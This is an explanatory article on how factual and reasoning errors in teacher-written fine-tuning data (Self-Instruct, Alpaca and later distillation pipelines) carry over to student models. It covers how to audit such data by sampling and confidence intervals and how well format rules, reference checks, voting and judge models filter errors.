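# How errors in teacher-written training data reach the student model

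## How one model writes training data for another, and what counts as an error

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, then chooses one according to those probabilities. After training on a very large body of text, a model can continue almost any passage, but it often fails to do what a user asks. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it further on instructions paired with the answers it should give, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People can write the answers, but this is slow and expensive, so many projects have another model write them. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, the model that trains on them is the student, and the student before this training is the base model.

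### What the training loss measures

Training adjusts the student's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. Write $x$ for the instruction together with any input, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The standard loss for one pair, which *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives for teacher-written answers, is

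$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term in the loss is small when the student gives a high probability to the next token in the teacher's answer, and large when it gives a low one. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of Australia, the teacher wrote "Sydney", and the student initially gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05 (treating each name as one token). The loss on this pair is −log 0.05, about 3.0. Training lowers it by raising the probability of "Sydney", which lowers the probabilities of other tokens, mainly "Canberra", because they must all sum to one. If the teacher had written "Canberra", the loss would have been about 0.1, leaving little to learn. One training step pushes up the target token's score with a strength proportional to one minus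 the token's current probability, which is 0.95 for the wrong answer here and 0.1 for the right one. A mistake the student would not have made therefore has a stronger effect per pair than a fact it already knows.

Distillation is the broader name for training a student to imitate a teacher. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In token-level distillation, which goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. In sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced in 2016, the student trains on complete texts that the teacher generated. A developer who uses the teacher through a commercial interface usually sees only the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the distillation objective then reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

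Text-only training data doesn't record the teacher's uncertainty. A teacher that assigns 60% probability to the right date and 40% to a wrong one will write the wrong date in about two of five samples, and each of those training pairs presents the wrong date as the only acceptable continuation. The developer can see the uncertainty only by sampling many answers to the same instruction and finding that they disagree.

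### Self-Instruct, step by step

The pipeline in *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is a good one to learn from because later projects have copied and modified it, and its prompts and filters are published. The teacher was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, in the version that had not been trained on instructions. The student was a copy of the same model.

"Self-Instruct" started with 175 seed tasks that its authors and their labmates wrote by hand, each with one instruction and one worked example. To get a new instruction, the pipeline drew eight existing instructions from the pool, six from the human-written seeds and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, which were included for variety. It listed them as Task 1 to Task 8 under a request to come up with a series of tasks, and GPT-3 continued from "Task 9:".

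GPT-3 then sorted each new instruction as either a classification task, which has a short fixed list of possible answers such as "positive" and "negative", or a non-classification task, using 31 labelled examples in the prompt as a guide. For non-classification tasks, it wrote an input first, such as a paragraph to summarise, and then the output. This order produced lopsided data for classification tasks. When the instruction was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so one label dominated. For classification tasks it therefore wrote the label first and then an input to fit. The order also affects where a mistake is likely to occur. A model may give the wrong answer when it writes the input first, or write an input that doesn't fit when it starts from the label, but in both cases the training data contains an input with the wrong label.

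The pipeline then filtered the generated data, adding a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, gaps allowed. The pipeline dropped instructions that were too long or too short, or that contained words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", which a text-only model usually cannot handle. It also dropped exact duplicates, outputs that repeated the input, and cases in which the same input appeared with different outputs. The filtered dataset had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. An instance is an output with its input, if the task needs one, and each instance together with its instruction makes one training pair. The average output was 19 words long, and the dataset cost about $600 to generate.

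None of these filters checks whether an answer is true. The rule against conflicting outputs comes closest, because two different answers to the same question often cannot both be right, but it misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time. A hand check of 200 pairs found that only 54% were valid in every part.

The human-written material also contained errors. One worked example in the prompt for writing inputs and outputs asks for all the country names in a paragraph about the James Bond novel *Dr. No*, but its sample answer includes "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese", which are not country names. The prompt included this example whenever GPT-3 wrote the input before the output. It is unknown whether the error affected any of the generated pairs.

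To fine-tune the student, Wang and colleagues joined each instruction and input into a prompt, using several layouts so that the student would not depend on one. They went through the data twice and gave the prompt zero weight in the loss, so the student was trained to produce the outputs but not the instructions.

Fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's score on 119 tasks that it had not trained on from 6.8 to 39.9 (ROUGE-L again, now between its answers and reference answers). That is close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written answers. Such faulty data could help this much because GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text before fine-tuning and did not stop when it should have. Even a pair with a wrong answer can teach a model to address the question and then stop.

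The wrong answers probably still made the student worse. When Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs but had a stronger version of InstructGPT rewrite the outputs, the resulting student did 10% better in human ratings. The rewritten answers may also have differed in style and completeness, so fixing errors may account for only part of the gain.

### What pipelines of 2025 and 2026 do differently

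In the rewriting experiment, GPT-3 wrote the instructions and InstructGPT wrote the answers. Dividing the work this way is now common. In *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026), a small question-answering project, Qwen3.6-27B wrote extra multiple-choice questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the worked solutions used to train a four-billion-parameter student. Other projects take most of their instructions from existing collections and use the teacher only for answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Japanese and English models whose developers gathered prompts from about twenty sources and had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answer most of them at three levels of effort.

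The answers have also grown longer. Instead of Self-Instruct's 19 words, the teacher now often writes a long reasoning trace, the working before the final answer, and the student trains on the trace too. In LLM-jp-4, the loss covers both the reasoning and the answer.

The third change is that many pipelines try to check correctness. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared mathematical answers with reference answers, ran code against test cases, and had other models score the rest. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) had a model write a question and its answer together, then answer the question alone several times. It discarded the pair if the majority disagreed with the original answer. Such checks can remove many examples. *ZGCM-1* (2026) kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidate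 reasoning examples, about 58%, but it also screened for structure and usefulness, so some rejected examples may have had correct answers. Zhao and colleagues warn users that their data still has shortcomings in factual accuracy, even after the checks.

### Four places where an error can enter

An error can occur in the instruction, the reasoning, or the final answer. A statement that is true of the teacher but false of the student also counts as an error.

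A faulty instruction may be meaningless, impossible to carry out, or missing something it needs. In the Self-Instruct data, GPT-3 wrote an instruction asking what an author's attitude to part-time work is, but supplied no text by any author. Its answer makes up a paragraph and then concludes that the author seems positive. The loss is computed only on the answer, so a pair like this trains the student to invent a document that the user forgot to attach, but not to write faulty instructions.

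Errors in the final answer are the most familiar kind. In another Self-Instruct pair, the question is how to buy a car with bitcoin without revealing one's identity. In the answer, the buyer gives the seller an unsigned transaction, and the seller signs it with his own private key. This cannot work because only the buyer's key can release the buyer's coins, but the answer is fluent and on topic, and a reader who knows nothing about bitcoin would probably accept it.

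A teacher can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Two slips in a calculation may cancel, or the teacher may guess correctly and justify the guess badly. Comparing the answer with a reference will not catch this, and for tasks that had no reference answer, the two scoring models used by Zhao and colleagues graded only the final part of the response. Yet the student is trained on every token of a false step, just as it is on the tokens of the answer. When the teacher writes reasoning for an answer that is already fixed, there is also a risk that nobody would have found the answer that way. The LLM-jp-4 developers used this method for a set of safety questions, keeping the original answers and having gpt-oss-120b supply only the reasoning.

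The last kind is easy to overlook because the statement is correct for the teacher. "I am ChatGPT" may be true when the teacher writes it but is false when the student repeats it. Statements about when a model's knowledge ends or which tools it can use can cause the same problem. *When2Call* (2025) describes a customer-service model that is asked about tomorrow's weather and should admit that it cannot answer, even if it saw a weather tool during training. An obscure fact can also belong here if the teacher knew it and the student does not, because the true training pair still teaches the student to assert something it has no basis for.

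In the adversarial conversations of *STEMMA* (2026), some models named the wrong company as their maker, usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Teacher-written pairs could cause this, but so could ordinary web text about famous chatbots, and the counts do not show which was responsible. To guard against such errors, the LLM-jp-4 developers, who adopted OpenAI's conversation format, replaced its default statement that the model is ChatGPT and had a judge model remove pairs that asked about the model itself. They then added 249 question-and-answer pairs about LLM-jp and its models, with answers written by the organisation's own volunteers. They also added 240 examples with varied names and dates, so that the student would read its identity from the text that opens each conversation.

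### When an error has propagated

A student that makes the same mistake as its teacher has not necessarily learned it from the pairs. In Self-Instruct the two are copies of one model, so the student shares GPT-3's misconceptions before fine-tuning begins. An error propagates when the student makes it more often than it would have made it without the faulty pairs. If $r_{\text{with}}$ is the student's error rate after training on the full data, and $r_{\text{without}}$ its rate after the same training with the faulty pairs corrected or taken out, the amount of propagation is

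$$r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}.$$

To measure the harm done by faulty training pairs, somebody would have to train a second student on clean pairs and compare the two. Comparing the student's error rate before and after training can mislead. Suppose a base model gets 30% of unit conversions wrong, and the student gets 20% wrong after fine-tuning. The training helped, but if clean pairs would have brought the rate down to 12%, the faulty pairs account for eight percentage points of the remaining error rate.

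*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a case in which the two methods nearly agree. The models had to score eight products and return a list of eight entries. The researchers trained a teacher on lists, a fifth of which stopped after the seventh entry, and the teacher then stopped early in 19.4% of its outputs. The student had almost never stopped early, but after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, its rate rose by 19.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 23.0). In five other student-teacher pairs, the student's rate rose by 19 to 23 points, and the teachers' rates were 21 to 22%. The students thus made the error about as often as their teachers did. The researchers planted this formatting error at a single point in the output, and a false belief about chemistry may well transfer differently.

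Li and colleagues measure the change in the student's error rate from before training, which is fair when that rate began near zero. If the student already makes the error occasionally, a control with clean data is needed to determine how much the training pairs added. They ran such a control in a related experiment, where the teacher graded the student's own outputs instead of writing answers for it. The student learned to end lists early from the teacher that had this error, but not from a teacher trained on complete lists.

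## Sampling the pairs to find and sort their errors

Self-Instruct's dataset has 82,439 pairs, too many to read in full, but a few hundred are enough for a usable estimate of the error rate if a program draws them at random, with every pair equally likely to be chosen. The first few hundred pairs in the file are a poor substitute, because a pipeline that puts its own earlier instructions back into the prompt can drift as it runs. Searching for suspicious pairs is a good way to learn what kinds of errors there are, but the share of errors among those pairs can't be used as an estimate for the whole dataset.

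### Drawing the sample

The estimate can depend on whether the program draws instructions or pairs. For Self-Instruct's hand check, Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random and then one pair at random for each. An instruction with five pairs was as likely to be drawn as an instruction with one, so each of the five pairs had a fifth of the single pair's chance. The result is an estimate for instructions, which would differ from an estimate for pairs if instructions with many pairs were easier or harder to answer than the rest.

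The sample should also come from the data that the student will train on. *QUEST* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates research tasks for web-search agents, along with small programs that grade the results. Four graduate students checked 50 of these programs and found grading errors in six. In the finished training data, ten annotators found only three faulty programs among 100, because later filtering had removed many weak examples. A sample from the earlier stage would have made the training data look worse than it was.

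Errors also tend to cluster in certain kinds of task. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub programming tasks where hidden tests decide whether a fix counts as correct. Of the tasks that a nine-billion-parameter model never solved in eight tries, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. People wrote these tasks and tests, but errors in teacher-written data may well be spread just as unevenly.

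An auditor who expects error rates to differ between groups of pairs can sample each group separately and weight its error rate by its share of the dataset. Suppose 90% of a dataset is arithmetic with 5% of answers wrong, and 10% is legal advice with 40% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. Averaging the two rates without weights would give 22.5%.

### What to mark on each pair

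For Self-Instruct, one author answered three questions about each sampled pair: whether the instruction describes a valid task, whether the input suits it, and whether the output is a correct and acceptable response. The separate answers show which part of a pair is wrong. One instruction in the dataset asks for a story in which each sentence uses a word picked from a list, but there is no list. The annotator marked the instruction valid, the input unsuitable and the output acceptable. In another pair, the instruction is "What is your salary?" and the output is a fragment of Python code, so only the output is wrong.

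When a pair contains a reasoning trace, reviewers need to grade the reasoning separately from the final answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a medical model before and after distillation on 784 questions that both versions answered correctly. Among the reasoning steps with a clear verdict, 22.1% were wrong before distillation and 37.5% after it. These figures come from a student's answers, not training pairs, but they show that many reasoning steps can be wrong even when the final answer is correct.

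Checking the instruction before the response saves work. Annotators for *MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of synthetic mathematics problems, checked the question, then the answer, and only then named the type of error and justified their choice. A general checklist will miss faults peculiar to one dataset. *When2Call* based its checklist on a reading of early versions of its data, listing every error found, and inspected 50 examples of each type after each change to the prompts. One fault specific to its task was that some questions meant to require a tool could also be answered vaguely without one. For instance, a request for a forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone can get the reply that the trees will grow a moderate amount, which is not entirely wrong even though the dataset treats it as wrong.

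A suspected error counts only once it has been confirmed. In the SWE-Gym audit, two language models flagged tests that might be unfair, but Zhang and colleagues counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that one of the models had written and run. For a factual answer, the equivalent check is to look up the claim. A marker who relies on how an answer reads will pass wrong answers that are fluent, such as the bitcoin instructions that cannot work.

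### Putting an interval on the result

The Self-Instruct annotator found that 92% of instructions were valid, 79% of inputs were suitable and 58% of outputs were correct. In 54% of pairs, all three were in order. A different random sample would have given slightly different figures, and a confidence interval shows how far they might plausibly have moved. For a share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ pairs, the Wilson interval runs between

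$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.54$ and $n = 200$, the centre is 0.539 and the half-width 0.068, so the interval is about 47% to 61%. If many auditors each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

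The size of the dataset hardly affects precision as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample. A sample of 200 pairs gives nearly the same precision for a dataset of 80,000 pairs as for one of eight million. Halving the width of the interval requires a sample about four times as large.

The Wilson formula is most useful when a check finds few errors or none. In the hand check of *QUEST*, all 100 sampled research tasks had correct final answers. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give an error rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, so a dataset of 10,000 such tasks could still contain about 370 wrong answers. Sampling more tasks would have been slow, since one task could take an annotator over an hour.

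An interval of this kind doesn't account for mistakes by the person marking. *TerminalWorld* (2026) uses a pipeline to turn recordings of people at work into a benchmark of command-line tasks. Three of its authors each judged whether the same 150 tasks kept to what the recorded person was trying to do, and they rejected 11, 15 and 17 tasks. Because the sample was the same, the difference comes entirely from judgment. Self-Instruct's interval of 47% to 61% rests on the judgment of one person, who was also an author of the work.

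### How a faulty instruction spoils the answer

Wang and colleagues don't report how many correct outputs went with unsuitable inputs, but their percentages imply at most eight in a sample of 200. The percentages correspond to 158 suitable inputs, 116 correct outputs and 108 pairs valid throughout. Since a pair that is valid throughout has both a suitable input and a correct output, only the other eight correct outputs could belong to unsuitable inputs.

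| | Output correct | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input suitable | 108 to 116 | 42 to 50 | 158 |
| Input unsuitable | 0 to 8 | 34 to 42 | 42 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

At least 108 of the 158 outputs (68%) with suitable inputs were correct, compared with at most 8 of the 42 (19%) with unsuitable inputs. Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large, because the Wilson intervals (61% to 75% and 10% to 33%) do not overlap.

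By the same figures, even a perfect check on inputs would leave at least half of the wrong outputs, because in those pairs the teacher failed at a task that had a suitable input. Dropping all 42 pairs with unsuitable inputs would leave 158, of which 42 to 50 would still have a wrong output. The share of wrong outputs would fall from 42% to between 27% and 32%.

The sample is less informative about invalid instructions, because only 16 of the 200 instructions were invalid. At most eight of those could have had a correct output, so the share of correct outputs was at least 59% for valid instructions and at most 50% for invalid ones. With so few invalid instructions, such a gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

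Even the larger gap shows only that bad inputs and bad outputs occur together. A difficult or strange task might cause both. The SWE-Gym audit gives stronger evidence of cause, because Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions and ran the model again. About half of the faulty tests they found required behaviour that the task description did not mention. They repaired 184 tasks, nearly all by adding the missing requirement to the description without revealing the solution. The same model then solved the repaired tasks 2.1 more times in eight tries on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, adding a sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. Some of the earlier failures may have been correct fixes for the task as described, so a failed check does not always mean a wrong answer.

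Sometimes a pair's answer is correct for a different question. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reports a hand check of 100 families of logic puzzles, each with a program that generates the puzzles and their answers. Eighty-five families were usable. In most of the failures, the pipeline had rewritten the description of a well-known problem but kept the original algorithm, so the answers didn't match the new description. One such mismatch can put the same error into every puzzle in the family.

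In mathematics, a correct answer depends even more strictly on the question. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) argues that a question that contradicts itself or is ill-posed cannot have a correct answer. The best a teacher can do is point out the problem.

### Six kinds of error in Alpaca and other datasets

In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) sorted errors by kind. They built three datasets in which they knew which pairs were wrong, mainly to test automatic scores for finding such pairs.

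One dataset started from P3, a collection that uses templates to turn older datasets into instructions. The researchers planted 12,237 errors in it by emptying outputs, swapping outputs between pairs, cutting instructions in half or replacing answers with text from a small model. Another dataset came from Super-Natural Instructions, a similar collection whose contributors had corrected mistakes during review. The researchers compared the old and new versions and found 455 tasks with changed outputs. In 17 of those tasks, all three annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples contained an error.

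Only the third dataset holds teacher-written text. It draws on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 pairs that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote using the Self-Instruct recipe. Volunteers later published a partly corrected version. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 Alpaca pairs that were missing from the corrected version, matched each with the most similar corrected pair, and asked annotators which of the two was better, without telling them which was which. This confirmed errors in 146 pairs.

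| Category | Example from Alpaca | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | The instruction asks for a flow chart of how a web browser works, and the output is empty | 13 |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | The output gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4, but it is 6.8 | 14 |
| Noise | The input field contains the words "No input required." | 77 |
| Underspecified input | The instruction asks for a tweet about an article, and the input is just "The article" | 13 |
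| Model-modality mismatch | The instruction asks for a summary of a newspaper article and supplies only its web address | 29 |
| Formatting | None in this sample; in Super-Natural Instructions, missing spaces run words together | 0 |

These counts don't measure Alpaca's error rate or show which errors are most common in it, because the volunteers had already changed or dropped all 300 pairs. They did this partly by rule, and a rule can detect the words "No input required" far more easily than a false date. Annotators also had instructions to treat doubtful cases as equal, which would exclude subtle errors. The scheme doesn't cover toxic, unsafe or hallucinated content.

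In several of the Alpaca examples, the teacher could not do the task but produced an answer anyway. It could not open web addresses, but it wrote a summary of the newspaper article under the title "The Rise of Artificial Intelligence", which closely follows the wording of the request. For the missing article about an animal rescue in Thailand, it wrote a tweet announcing that 63 bears had been freed from traffickers. It reported a mean income of $50,000 when given only the words "Dataset of 500 people with the variable 'income'".

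A request for a summary is usually followed by a summary, so a language model will probably write one even when the article is missing. It can take the subject from the request and fill in the rest with plausible details. The pipeline may encourage this, because every worked example in Self-Instruct's published prompt for writing inputs and outputs completes the task, and none shows GPT-3 an answer saying that something is missing.

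Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat such pairs as errors because an assistant should ask for the missing material, but the Self-Instruct annotator marked the invented paragraph about part-time work as acceptable and blamed the input. Such pairs help explain why 58% of Self-Instruct's outputs passed while only 54% of its pairs were valid in every part. Someone worried about a student that makes things up should use the stricter rule and write it down before marking begins.

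### Settling disagreements between annotators

The three Donkii annotators each marked the pairs alone and then discussed them. A pair counted as an error only if all three agreed after the discussion. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose discussion over a majority vote because even experts sometimes missed a crucial detail and changed their minds when a colleague pointed it out. For example, the output about the mean correctly adds the numbers to 34 but then gives 34 divided by five as 6.4 instead of 6.8, which a quick reader will probably miss. If two annotators missed this error and one caught it, a majority vote would record the pair as correct.

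The researchers acknowledge that discussion kept them from reliably measuring how often the annotators agreed. Agreement figures are useful because they show which judgments are unreliable. The usual measure, kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *MathDebugger*, annotators judging whether answers were correct reached a kappa of 0.87 on simple problems and 0.76 on challenging ones. An auditor who keeps the independent marks from before the discussion would have both the agreement figure and the better final verdict.

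### Error counts from 2025 and 2026

Self-Instruct's figures describe GPT-3 in 2022. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *REFINE-AF*, but with models that were already old. They asked the Self-Instruct questions about 100 pairs from each of three small models, Llama 2 in two sizes and Mistral 7B. Between 90% and 95% of instructions were valid, 76% to 83% of inputs were suitable, and 58% to 65% of outputs were correct. With samples of 100, the differences between the three models could easily be chance. Roy and colleagues do not give the share of pairs in which the instruction, input and output were all valid, so nobody can repeat the calculation about inputs and outputs with their data.

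More recent datasets have far fewer wrong answers. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model write competitive programming problems and others solve them. For each problem, they kept the solution that did best on tests whose expected outputs were set by a vote among the candidate solutions. They dropped the roughly 37% of problems on which GPT-5 passed no tests. In a hand check of 150 random remaining tasks, 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct solution.

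Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, asked a clinician to read 60 items from an early version of a medical training set. Six contained a factual error, four an unsafe recommendation, and ten an ambiguous question; the clinician rejected ten items overall. Seven of the ten ambiguous questions came from the exam-style questions, one of the set's three sources. The researchers changed the pipeline afterwards, so these figures do not describe the data they released. When they gave the same items to two judge models, each found only three of the six factual errors. An audit that uses a judge model instead of a person can therefore greatly underestimate the error rate.

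The table collects the share of wrong answers in these hand checks, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Source | Material checked | Wrong answers | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 200 general pairs | 42% | 35–49% |
| Roy and colleagues, 2025 | 100 general pairs from each of three models | 35–42% | 26–52% across the three |
| *When2Call*, 2025 | 150 answers about using tools | 6% | 3–11% |
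| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 150 programming solutions | 12.7% | 8–19% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, 2026 | 60 medical items, early version | 10% with a factual error | 5–20% |
| *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, 2026 | 100 families of logic puzzles | 10% | 6–17% |
| *QUEST*, 2026 | 100 research tasks | 0% | 0–4% |

The fall from 42% to around 10% is probably real, but better teachers are only part of the reason. Several of the newer pipelines filtered out much of their output before anyone sampled it. *QUEST*, for example, started with 17,000 research tasks and kept 5,934. The newer pipelines also cover narrower subjects, many with answers that a program can check. Error rates may still be much higher for open-ended advice. In a small dataset for students planning to study abroad, a judge model found a clear factual error in 11 of 40 answers, according to *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier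 GPUs* (2025).

Questions can lag behind answers. The *When2Call* developers passed 94% of answers in their last check but only 82% of 100 questions.

The share of problems that an audit removes can be higher than the share with errors. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes an audit of 5,440 mathematics problems from OpenThoughts, a public set of reasoning data. GPT-5.6-Sol checked each problem's question, reference answer and worked solution. The audit removed duplicates and problems that the model could not confirm to be sound, which left 3,322. The share with an actual error must therefore be lower than the 39% removed.

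A pair rated as high quality can still contain a wrong answer. In *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024) rated 67 of 100 Japanese pairs written by GPT-4 as high quality, against 42 of 100 from a machine translation of Alpaca. They judged whether the text was fluent and followed the expected format. They deliberately did not check whether the answers were correct, because they considered the purpose of instruction data to be teaching a model to follow instructions, not teaching it facts.

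### Errors that follow a pattern

An error rate of 10% could mean unrelated mistakes or a few mistakes that recur in many pairs. The evidence points towards recurring mistakes, though much of it comes from simple labelling tasks. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70b label sentences by the relationship they express, and about half of its labels were wrong. For comparison, they took the correct labels and corrupted about half of them at random.

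They then drew a confusion matrix for each version, a grid with a row for every true label and a column for every label assigned. In the randomly corrupted data, every row looked alike, with about half of the labels correct and the rest spread evenly. In the model's data, the share of correct labels varied widely from row to row, and the mistakes reflected how the categories relate to one another. For example, a model might often confuse "part of an object" with "member of a group" but rarely confuse either with "cause of an event". Three different language models produced similar matrices, so a second model checking the first would probably share some of its mistakes.

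For the medical data, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer each multiple-choice question eight times. It never reached the recorded answer on 7.7% of the questions that the same model had generated from exam-style examples. On 6.3% of the questions, or about four-fifths of those misses, every recorded attempt chose the same wrong letter. Looking only at questions missed all eight times favours repeatable errors, and some of the recorded answers may be wrong. Still, a model that was guessing would seldom choose the same wrong answer every time.

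Recurring errors do not invalidate the interval, since a random sample estimates the overall rate whether errors cluster or not. They do make a low rate less reassuring. Suppose 0.5% of Self-Instruct's pairs, about 412 of them, all repeated one false claim. The chance that a random sample of $n$ pairs misses a fault present in a share $s$ of the dataset is

$$(1-s)^n,$$

which for 200 pairs is $0.995^{200}$, or 37%. It would take about 600 pairs to bring that down to 5%. Even when the sample does include the fault, it will typically contain only one or two examples, which look like isolated slips. The way to tell is to search the full dataset for other pairs on the same subject and read those too.

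## Choosing filters and estimating the errors that pass them

Developers can check pairs by hand to measure the errors in a dataset, but they leave most of the cleaning to filters. Every filter keeps some wrong pairs and throws out some correct ones. Fast filters check very little of each pair, and pipelines usually run them first so that slower filters have fewer pairs to process.

*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (Tian, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses most of the common filters. Three teachers answered the same 1.89 million instructions, and an automatic check specific to each type of task scored every answer from 0 to 1. If an answer scored below 0.9, the teacher tried again until one passed.

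### Format rules

A format rule checks the form of a pair, not its meaning. Tian and colleagues dropped incomplete instructions, answers that lacked either the reasoning or the final answer, and conversations with an odd number of turns. They also dropped instructions containing web addresses, which would have removed the Alpaca pair in which the teacher summarised a newspaper article it could not open. Such rules take almost no compute and catch empty, cut-off and garbled text, but they miss errors such as a false date in a well-formed sentence.

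Filters can also throw out good data. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a programming model on records of a teacher working through a codebase step by step. About a quarter of the records in one of their sets exceeded the student's 32,000-token limit, and the simplest filter would drop them all. Yet a student trained on 3,000 records that slightly exceeded the limit, with the ends cut off, solved 43.0% of test tasks, compared with 40.6% for a student trained on 3,000 records that fit. The gap is small enough to be partly chance. Shen and colleagues suspect that the longer records came from harder tasks.

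Perplexity filters take a little more compute because a language model has to process each answer. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to that model, and Tian and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each teacher. The filter will probably let through a widespread misconception written in ordinary prose, because it is easy to predict, and may reject a correct but unusual proof.

### Reference answers and code tests

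When a problem comes with a reference answer, a program can compare the teacher's final answer with it. For mathematics, Tian and colleagues first used Math-Verify, a program that can recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, and then, if necessary, a small language model. This comparison catches both random and systematic errors, provided the reference is right. Of the checks that take little compute, it protects best against systematic errors, because the reference usually comes from somewhere other than the teacher. The protection is much weaker if another model wrote the reference.

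Reference matching passes bad reasoning that ends in the right answer, and this is more likely when the teacher gets repeated tries. Suppose the teacher guesses at random on a question with four options. The chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. The pair that passes then contains a correct letter and an invented justification. A teacher that is given the reference answer before writing its reasoning can produce the same kind of pair.

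Code tests are similar, but they check what a program does. Tian and colleagues ran each solution on up to ten test cases in an isolated environment and scored it by the share it passed. With a threshold of 0.9, a solution that failed one test in ten still entered the training data. Tests catch crashes and wrong results on the inputs they cover, but they miss faults that appear only on other inputs. The tests can also be wrong, as in SWE-Gym, where many rejected correct fixes.

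### Agreement among several answers

If there is no reference answer, a developer can have a model answer the same question several times and compare the results. Random errors tend to differ from one try to the next, so the most common answer is usually right. But systematic errors repeat, and a vote reinforces whichever answer the model usually gives. With two possible answers and nine independent tries, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time if the model errs on 30% of tries, and about 90% of the time if it errs on 70%. The medical questions on which gpt-oss-120b chose the same wrong letter in every recorded try would pass any filter that relied on that model's agreement with itself.

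Agreement is more useful for finding impossible instructions. When a problem lacks a number it needs, the model has to invent one, and it will probably invent different numbers on different tries. The CoT-Self-Instruct filter uses this effect by discarding a pair when most of the later answers disagree with the original one.

Yu and colleagues started with 5,000 problems that Qwen3-4B had written, and 2,926 passed this filter. A looser rule, which required only that at least half of the later answers agree with one another, kept 4,034. The looser rule does not detect when a problem's original answer was wrong, although it can replace that answer with the majority's. Neither rule can distinguish faulty problems from hard ones, because the later answers may disagree in both cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter removes problems of both kinds.

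### Judge models

A judge model can grade any pair, including advice and essays that have no reference answers or tests. It takes more compute because a large model must read the whole pair, and its verdicts are less reliable than a comparison with a sound reference. The judges in the medical audit, for example, missed half of the factual errors.

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge to filter question-and-answer pairs about two technical manuals. The judge rated each pair from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and they kept only those that scored 10. Experts separately marked 100 pairs and found 24 ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without missing context. The judge removed about 71% of these.

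The judge also removed many good pairs. It cut the two sets by 26% and 32%, while the experts had found only 18% and 30% of the pairs they sampled to be ill-formed. If those samples were typical, the judge removed roughly 15% of the good pairs.

Of the filters described here, only a judge can assess whether reasoning is valid, and it does this less well when the final answer is right. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on model-written solutions to competition mathematics in which people had marked reasoning errors. It missed the error in 6.5% of solutions with a wrong final answer and in 17% of those with a correct one. This affects any pipeline that runs a judge after reference matching, because every faulty solution left by then has a correct final answer.

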